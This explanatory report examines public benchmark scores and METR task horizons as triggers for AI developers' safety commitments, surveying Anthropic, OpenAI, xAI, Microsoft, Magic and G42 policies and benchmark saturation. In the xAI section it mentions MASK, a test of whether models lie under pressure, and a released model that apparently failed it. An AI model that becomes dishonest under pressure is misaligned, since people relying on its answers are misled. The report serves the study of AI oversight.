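# Public benchmark scores and task-horizon measures as triggers for AI safety commitments

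## What is a capability trigger, and which public measures could set one off?

A capability trigger is the "if" half of an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated safety measure if AI systems are observed to reach a stated capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a typical example: if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then its developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

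Most of these policies describe the dangerous capability in words and leave the testing largely to the company. Another kind of trigger would use publicly available numbers, such as a model's score on a published test or the length of task it can complete.

If-then commitments are appealing because people disagree widely about when dangerous AI will arrive, if it ever does. Christopher Painter of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and advises companies on their policies, describes this appeal in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). Someone who thinks the dangers are decades off can accept the commitment, because if they are right it never requires anything. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), such a commitment sets out who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. This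 assumes a reliable trigger, since a sceptic who expects false alarms has plenty to lose by agreeing.

### Karnofsky's example

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, walked through one commitment in detail in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. (He is married to the president of Anthropic and has disclosed a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

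Karnofsky's "if" is a tripwire capability, which a model has when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He mainly has chemical and biological weapons in mind. In footnotes, he gives rough numbers. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent.

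His "then" requires the developer to ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice out of the model. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

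The test comes between the two, and it is hard to design. The decisive experiment would give some novices the model and others only a search engine and textbooks, ask both groups to make the weapon, and count the successes, but nobody can run it. Testers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future AI over chat, which would show where novices need help but wouldn't measure any model. Mostly, they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

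A set of questions about weapons works as a rule-out test because it is easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that fails is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon, but passing shows very little, since answering questions is much easier than guiding an amateur through months of laboratory work. Most public benchmarks are much more like these question sets than like a trial of that laboratory work.

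In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) expected models to start passing the easy tests and proposed "limit evals" for when they did: the hardest relevant tests that someone could in principle run within a year or so. In one example, the model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the tripwire capability, but the developer would have no practical way to show this, so Karnofsky proposed that the developer act as though the model probably had it. He also set a high bar for choosing tripwires. The threat should, for instance, have a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, and cheap precautions should not be enough to remove it. His six candidates cover chemical and biological weapons (two), cyber operations (two), mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research.

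### Why a public measure appeals

Companies often use internal tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) objects that outsiders then cannot verify whether a model has reached the trigger, or whether one company's trigger is as strict as another's. A company with a weak or unverifiable trigger puts pressure on its rivals to match it. The paper proposes a common minimum standard with a shared method of measurement, and would let each company set a stricter one.

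Even when a company gives inspectors broad access, outsiders have to trust someone else's account of the findings. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to training data, unreleased results and staff, to find out how fast the company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. With a public test score, a reader can at least see the number and how the tester got it.

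Past results on a public measure also let developers forecast roughly when models will reach a trigger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the length of task AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A developer can extend that trend to the trigger and start the security work beforehand. Karnofsky claims this kind of planning is one of the main benefits of if-then commitments. Painter says companies often ask METR which specific tests can represent each tripwire in their policies. At least one developer has written a public score into its policy, a result above 50% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commended the number but criticised the private tests listed with it, which were not described.

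### Three families of measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects problems from competitive programming websites, and the usual score is the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to quote, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them.

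METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's task horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. A three-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an expert three hours, not to how long the model works. METR estimates horizons from over a hundred software tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

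A composite index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and compares their difficulty using models that have taken several of them. A model rates as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as harder if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate both together. New tests can then replace saturated ones without breaking the series. A score has no meaning on its own, so the scale is defined by fixing the scores of two models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) at 150. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which includes internal tests and unreleased models, and its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

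### The working pieces of a trigger

Suppose a developer promises, "If a model reaches a task horizon of ten hours, we will protect its weights against theft by foreign states." This promise leaves several things open, though it sounds about as definite as such promises get.

A trigger based on task horizons needs to specify both the success rate and the version of the measure. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it found a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Leaving out the success rate makes the threshold uncertain by a factor of about ten. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new values generally fell within the old margins of error, but a model close to a threshold could cross it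 because of such an update, without the model itself having changed.

A model's measured time horizon may also change with the tester's harness (the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory, retries and limits) or with a larger computing budget. METR tests most models with its own harness and runs each about eight times per task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. Getting a model to show its full ability, known as elicitation, takes skill, and the Carnegie Endowment primer calls for experienced researchers with time to spend on it. Otherwise there is an elicitation gap, a difference between what the test showed and what a determined user could obtain.

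The promise also doesn't specify which models count as "a model". METR's public chart covers released models, while the most capable one may be running inside the company. Including unreleased models can change the estimate. Anthropic put its own acceleration at 1.7 times in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. METR arrived at 1.9 and, according to Infobae, attributed the difference to including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

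A trigger should be set below the dangerous level of capability, with enough margin to cover measurement errors and any improvements the developer makes between tests. In its 2023 policy, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It aimed for a sixfold margin, so that a model should not go from clearly safe to dangerous between two tests.

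How to treat uncertainty is the part of a trigger that drafters most easily forget, and it can determine whether the trigger is met. Lee notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit was over 20 hours, which METR attributed largely to noise. If the ten-hour promise is judged by the upper limit, Opus 4.5 triggers it in late 2025. If it is judged by the central estimate, Opus 4.6 triggers it a few months later, and if it is judged by the lower limit, neither model does.

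The last part of the commitment is the "then", the action the trigger requires. If that action is protection "against theft by foreign states", the commitment needs a standard that someone can audit, a deadline, and a rule for what happens to the model until that protection is in place.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can produce a false alarm, where it fires without the danger, or a missed alarm, where the danger arrives and it doesn't fire. Memorised test answers make false alarms more likely, and weak elicitation makes missed alarms more likely. For any given measure, lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

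False alarms and missed alarms both do harm. Painter mentions AI companies with fewer than 30 employees, which might have to halt research and move the whole team onto security to meet a strict requirement. That effort is wasted if the model is harmless. A missed alarm leaves a dangerous model on ordinary servers. False alarms can also lead people to ignore a real one. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an evaluation that is too strict may lose people's trust by the time a real risk emerges. This is a problem for rule-out tests, which tend to fire early when used as triggers. Firing early is tolerable when the response is a closer look, but much less so when it is a halt.

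### Levels and rates

The ten-hour promise is a level trigger, which fires when a measure passes a fixed value. A rate trigger fires when a measure rises faster than a stated rate. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research combines both. It trips if AI can do all the work of a top company's main research teams for a similar cost, or if AI by any mechanism dramatically accelerates progress compared with the pace of 2022–2024. The second condition covers systems that speed up research without resembling a human researcher.

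Anterola and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Their trigger fires when progress runs at five times the earlier trend or more, over at least three months:

$$\frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}} \ge 5\,r_0, \qquad t_n - t_{n-k} \ge 3 \text{ months}$$

Here $C_n$ is the index score of a company's newest leading model, $C_{n-k}$ is that of an earlier one, the $t$'s are their release dates, and $r_0$ is the yearly gain during a fixed past period. They tested the trigger on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026. Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's index, against 145 for Opus 4.5, released 134 days before. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16, which is below the trigger's threshold of five. The baseline period has to stay fixed because, if it moved forward with the data, steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and the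 ratio might never reach five.

With a rate trigger, drafters don't have to say at which score the danger begins, which nobody knows for automated research. But a rate trigger needs at least two good measurements and an agreed baseline, while a level trigger needs one good measurement.

### What a good trigger has to do

Gekker and colleagues say that a capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond strongly to the threat, and that experts looking at the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want people to debate the threshold while designing the test, before there are any results. A public measure used in a safety commitment has to meet somewhat broader requirements.

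A capability trigger has to track the danger. Naam contends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task horizon fails this requirement, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trend implies. The trigger must also go off early enough to leave time to build the promised safeguard before the danger arrives, which may take years for strong security.

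A trigger has to resist manipulation by the companies it binds. A company could train its models on the test or, as Anterola and colleagues point out, hold back a release so that the measured pace stays under the threshold. The measure also has to remain informative until models reach the threshold. METR built research tasks that take human experts eight hours, and by early 2025, Painter reports, models already did about as well on them as the humans had done in their first two hours. He suggested that some triggers might have to rest on other evidence, such as how much a company uses AI in its own research, or reports of incidents.

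Finally, outsiders must be able to check the measure, which conflicts with the other requirements. Publishing the tasks lets anyone repeat the test, but the answers can then end up in the next model's training data. The laboratory trials that most closely reflect the weapons danger are slow, expensive and hard for outsiders to repeat, while the tests anyone can rerun in an afternoon are mostly easy question sets.

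## Which commitments have used test scores, and what became of them?

METR has drafted a template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers whose models trail the leading ones. It uses public test scores to determine when cheap testing is no longer enough. A developer can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risks while three conditions hold: the model scores below a set threshold on each of several general benchmarks, it scores below a set threshold on each of several benchmarks more closely related to the dangers, and the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences. If any condition fails, stricter rules apply.

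METR leaves the score thresholds blank for the developer to fill in, but suggests example benchmarks with reference scores. It advises setting the general thresholds below the scores of the best models of early 2024, and the hazard thresholds well below the scores of both those models and human experts. In the table, GPT-4o, o1 and o1-preview are OpenAI models from 2024, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

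| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Reference scores in METR's template |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | GPT-4o 85.7%, o1 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions | GPT-4o 39.0%, o1 42.6% |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| ProtocolQA (hazard) | Answer questions about laboratory protocols | o1-preview 73.1%, human experts 79% |
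| BioLP-bench (hazard) | Find the mistake planted in a biology protocol | o1 33%, average expert 38.4% |
| eyeballvul (hazard) | Find security flaws in code | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% (a score that also penalises false reports) |
| LiveCodeBench (hazard) | Solve competition programming problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

The template will produce many false alarms because a score above the threshold on any one benchmark is enough to trigger it. METR accepts this and wants the thresholds set low because it considers simple benchmarks an approximate proxy for risky capabilities.

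When a model reaches a threshold, a named person tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company. The developer then runs rule-out tests to try to show that the model fails them even after fine-tuning and with better prompts and tools. A committee and an outside organisation review the results. If they cannot rule out the ability being tested, the developer installs the matching safeguards, or halts development and deployment until it can. It also halts if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate for the model. An MMLU score can therefore lead to a halt, but only after people have reviewed much better evidence.

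The template also tries to give the developer some warning. The developer fits scaling laws, which relate scores to training compute, to estimate how much more compute would take a model past a threshold, and shares the estimates with the auditor every few months. For the dangerous abilities themselves, METR asks the developer to publish both a score below which it feels confident that the model lacks the ability and its best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. Publishing both would show the developer's safety margin.

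### Scores that lead to closer testing

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench in its AGI Readiness Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies, quotes the requirements. If a model exceeds 50% at the end of a training run, Magic must write a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards into its policy before it develops the model substantially further or releases it. If the tests are not ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are.

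Reaching the threshold triggers preparation, and Magic must halt only if that preparation is late. This seems a sensible use of a coding score, which can show that a company has become a serious developer without showing that its model is dangerous. The 50% threshold was just above the 48.8% that METR lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, so Magic was in effect promising to be ready when it caught up with the leaders. Leading models have since scored well above it. Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% for MAI-Thinking-1 on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. The two versions contain different problems, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but a developer with a competitive coding model in 2026 would very probably be over 50%.

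Although LiveCodeBench is public, Magic does not appear to have published a score on it for its models. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether they have passed the threshold that triggers its commitment.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, compares its models with outside models instead of setting a threshold score. According to METR's survey, it first runs public and in-house benchmarks relevant to a danger. If its model scores lower on the public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the dangerous level, G42 presumes that its own model is also below that level. Otherwise it tests the model in depth. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, lists such relative assessments among the common types.

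This rule saves a smaller developer a lot of expensive testing. It also ties the threshold to models that testers have studied directly, rather than to a bare percentage. But it depends on a supply of cleared models. When leading developers can no longer clear their newest models, as has happened in biology, the comparison models become outdated and new G42 models soon outscore them all. Every new model then needs in-depth testing under the rule. This errs on the side of safety, but the benchmark no longer helps decide which models need that testing.

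Microsoft has a more elaborate version. In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the law makes the first cut. Any model that counts as a frontier model under EU, Californian or New York rules goes through a "leading indicator assessment", as do models that Microsoft has fine-tuned heavily. The assessment uses benchmarks for six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
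- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft treats these as precursors to weapons or attacks, and hopes to replace them with more direct tests of the dangers as those tests mature. It runs the assessment several times during training, again before deployment, and at least every six months after that.

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, which includes adversarial testing, serious attempts to elicit its capabilities, and sometimes outside experts. Microsoft then uses written descriptions to rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. Only this deeper assessment can lead to restrictions. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards before deployment, and Microsoft promises to pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

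In describing leading indicators, the framework names no benchmark and no score that would count as frontier. It does require that the best models typically score under 70% on any benchmark used. Most of the results Microsoft published for MAI-Thinking-1 come from tests that no longer meet this requirement. The model scored 97.0% and 94.5% on two years' papers of the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench. Only its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, was below 70%, at 52.8%, but the requirement depends on the best models' scores, and other companies' models may do better.

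Changing the tests as models improve keeps them informative, but it also means the threshold is not fixed. For each new benchmark, Microsoft decides privately what counts as frontier performance. Readers therefore cannot tell from MAI-Thinking-1's scores whether Microsoft was required to assess the model more deeply.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on tests for its Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Models are meant to reach the alert threshold before they reach the level itself. In its 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but judged that it had not reached the level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. The tests behind the alert were largely its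 own, so the public learned the outcome but had to trust the company about the threshold.

The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for each danger. The framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment when a model crosses the yellow line, and for suspending development or deployment when it crosses the red line. In the laboratory's first round of tests, no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it in biology and chemistry. Many of the tested models came from companies that had made no promise under the framework, so the results did not oblige those companies to do anything.

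### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's policy comes closest to a number that directly blocks a release. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, presented its August 2025 framework as setting out quantitative thresholds. METR's survey quotes two. To deploy a system, xAI required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test built with the nonprofit SecureBio. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

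Both numbers limit how a model behaves and don't measure what it can do. A model could become twice as good at virology without changing either number, as long as it or the filters around it kept refusing. The limits belong to the "then" side of a commitment because they test whether the safeguard works. When xAI (2025) revised the framework that December, it listed capability benchmarks, including BioLP-bench, Cybench (a set of 40 hacking challenges), and a test of practical virology. But it set no limit for any of them, and said only that it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

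Soon after setting the limit on dishonesty, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. It wrote that the model's MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns", since it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. This wording implies that the model had failed the test. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that under the framework the limit applied to every deployment, whatever the model was for.

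The post also calls the thresholds nearly meaningless, since meeting them is little evidence of safety. This is true of the MASK threshold, which a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would have passed. Still, it was a published limit on a public benchmark, which outsiders are supposed to be able to check. They did check it, which led to a complaint on a forum but no change to the release.

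xAI replaced the framework with a new one that took effect on 30 June 2026. Neither limit appears in it. xAI (2026) describes risk tiers and safety margins without giving values for them, and rests the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. The named benchmarks have gone too.

xAI's assessment of cyber risk also changed between the two versions. In December 2025, it reported that outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, and it relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models in general could already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, exploit development and planning. xAI had no numerical capability trigger for cyber operations, so this change could not have activated one.

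### Where scores stand in the law

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, the number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities". The annex doesn't specify a benchmark or a score. The Commission may add indicators and benchmarks later, and a provider whose model is above the compute threshold may argue that it is an exception.

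Legislators probably preferred compute because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how to administer a test. But a compute threshold only identifies which models deserve attention. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, as quoted in METR's survey, asks companies to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier beyond what the model has reached. Each company chooses its own measure.

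The Code also asks for lighter tests at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. It suggests triggers such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development and user access. The results can then trigger deeper tests, much as in Microsoft's framework. Similarly, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but it doesn't set any threshold itself.

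OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on the compute thresholds in the law, but its older Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that defines dangerous capabilities, does not.

### Thresholds in words

METR surveyed twelve policies and singled out only Magic's and xAI's as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. xAI has since dropped its numbers. The larger developers mostly rely on written descriptions.

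A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one of its research thresholds at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the version of Microsoft's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level for autonomy if it can do a range of tasks worth "multiple days" of generalist human labour. This is close to a task horizon, but it specifies no success rate or set of tasks, and an expert could argue either way about whether many models reach it.

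Describing a dangerous capability in words has advantages over setting a test score. A description such as "can help a novice make a weapon" keeps its meaning after every existing benchmark, which is only a proxy for the danger, has become obsolete. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science of assessing such risks is young. A description also lets testers use the best evidence available at the time, including trials with human participants.

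Terms such as "meaningful" and "significantly" determine where the threshold is, and the company decides what they mean. This makes it harder for anyone else to hold the company to its word. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

### Acting before the answer is clear

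Judgement works well enough when a model is plainly harmless or plainly dangerous. In 2025 the leading models were neither, and developers began applying safeguards without having decided that a model had passed a threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 called for better protection against theft of the model's weights and for measures to stop people using the model to make weapons. Anthropic acted because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 could give the help described in its threshold. It had not established that the model could give such help. OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help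 a novice cause severe harm.

The written trigger for the safeguards was a dangerous ability, but in practice they came into force when tests could no longer rule that ability out. This kind of trigger takes effect earlier, and the company doesn't have to prove that its own product is dangerous. It suits safeguards that are practical to adopt even if they prove unnecessary. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could implement ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, partly with classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

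### Anthropic's third version

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The company had found fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The main example was biology, where its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold, though one clause refers to a doubling of the rate of progress.

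This "zone of ambiguity", as Anthropic calls it, made it harder for the policy to influence others. The company had hoped that when it reached a threshold, it could publicly show other developers and governments the evidence and ask them to act too. Because Anthropic was itself uncertain, it had only a weak case to make.

Anthropic gives two further reasons for the rewrite. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to put in place the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for the highest levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

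In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised that if it could not put the required protections in place, even in a temporary form, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It had also promised to pause the training of any model of comparable ability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The map from capabilities to safeguards is now mainly a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its own safety goals, which it describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments", and will openly grade its progress on them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, what protects against misuse, and how far its measures fall short of its own recommendations.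 Outside experts must review some of these reports, although Anthropic said in February 2026 that its current models did not yet require this.

The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause because of inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics saw this as confirming a pattern in which companies change their thresholds as models reach them.

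There is a fair amount of evidence for the charge that developers change their commitments as they approach the triggers. xAI made an exception that its limit did not provide for, and later removed the limit. About a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it revised the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but added that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Policies on a new technology have to change as people learn, and several developers say so in theirs, but a commitment is rather weak if the developer may rewrite the trigger before reaching it.

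Anthropic's record is more mixed than the charge suggests. In May 2025 the company did more than a literal reading of its threshold yet required, and it says it built better safeguards because of the policy than it otherwise would have. It also says it considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, but rejected this because it would defeat the purpose. Anthropic writes that it chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and its critics hardly dispute that timing. Anthropic presents the decision as candour about promises it could not keep alone, while the critics answer that a commitment matters most when it has become hard to keep.

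Only the first of Anthropic's reasons concerns measurement. If a public test had shown beyond dispute in early 2026 that a Claude model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have needed safeguards that it believed no single company could build, and its competitors had not agreed to slow down. The pressure to rewrite the policy would have been at least as great. A clear result might also have given governments the evidence that Anthropic had been unable to offer them.

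## How long does a benchmark score stay useful as a line?

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. By 17 November, the company's newest model, GPT-6.2, had reached 95.8% on the puzzles and 100% on the games. All four scores come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs both tests. Someone looking only at the puzzle scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had hardly improved in those four months, even though they went from near failure to a perfect score on the games.

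A level trigger needs a test on which scores still change as models approach dangerous capabilities. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had almost stopped changing by July, and ARC-AGI-3 would have been little use in April, when every leading model scored under 1%.

### Why scores start flat, climb and stop

Exam designers often describe a test question with a logistic curve, which also suits AI models reasonably well:

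$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}, \qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a(\theta-b)$$

Here $P$ is the chance that a model solves the question, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The second form gives the log-odds, which rise linearly with ability, while the pass rate $P$ follows an S-curve. If a model's log-odds rise by one unit, a pass rate of 1% becomes 2.7%, 50% becomes 73%, and 95% becomes 98%. The same gain in ability therefore changes the pass rate much more in the middle of the range than near either end.

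A benchmark score averages many such curves. The score rises gradually if the questions vary widely in difficulty and abruptly if they are all about equally hard. Epoch AI found this pattern when it sorted competition mathematics problems by difficulty. In 2025, publicly available models solved over 95% of the problems rated 5 or lower. On problems rated 6 or 7, GPT-5 solved just over two-thirds, although it solved each of them at least once in four attempts. An exam of only the easier problems would already have been saturated, while scores on the harder ones could still differ between models.

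Noise drowns out differences in ability at the flat ends of the curve, where scores are very low or very high. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the puzzle benchmark of that name, treats scores below 5% as generally meaningless, because a model can gain a few points through crude rules or lucky pattern matches. Near the top, the remaining failures may come from broken questions or dropped connections as easily as from a lack of ability.

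ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule makes scores rise even more slowly at first. For each level that a model completes, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 100, the model gets 1%. With 50 actions it gets 4%, and with 20 it gets 25%. A model that finished every game but took ten times as many actions as a person would therefore score about 1%.

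ARC Prize expected this rule to keep models' scores low for longer than it did. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it had thought models would still need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. It found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a human once it understands a game. Such a model can go from almost no credit for a level to nearly full credit in one step, so the middle of the curve is very steep.

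### Three score histories

The table gives leading scores on the two ARC tests and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems that can take a specialist several days.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% (o3) | | |
| July 2025 | | | 6.25% (o4-mini) |
| Late 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | | 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| January 2026 | | | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
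| March 2026 | | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| 1 May 2026 | | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | |
| June 2026 | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5) | 1.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 88% (Claude Fable 5, corrected set) |
| 9 July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | 7.78% (GPT-5.6) | |
| 24 July 2026 | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) | |
| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness) | 100% (GPT-6.1 Sol, corrected set) |
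| November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2, harness not stated) | |

The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for about ten weeks. The top score at launch was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and ARC Prize's revised paper raised it to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 was no better on 1 May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Around the start of June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of 1.5%. The record then roughly quadrupled in the 15 days between GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

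The 62.7% in September comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same simple interface. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, published results may come from either harness. The near-perfect scores from later in the autumn may therefore not be comparable with the 62.7%.

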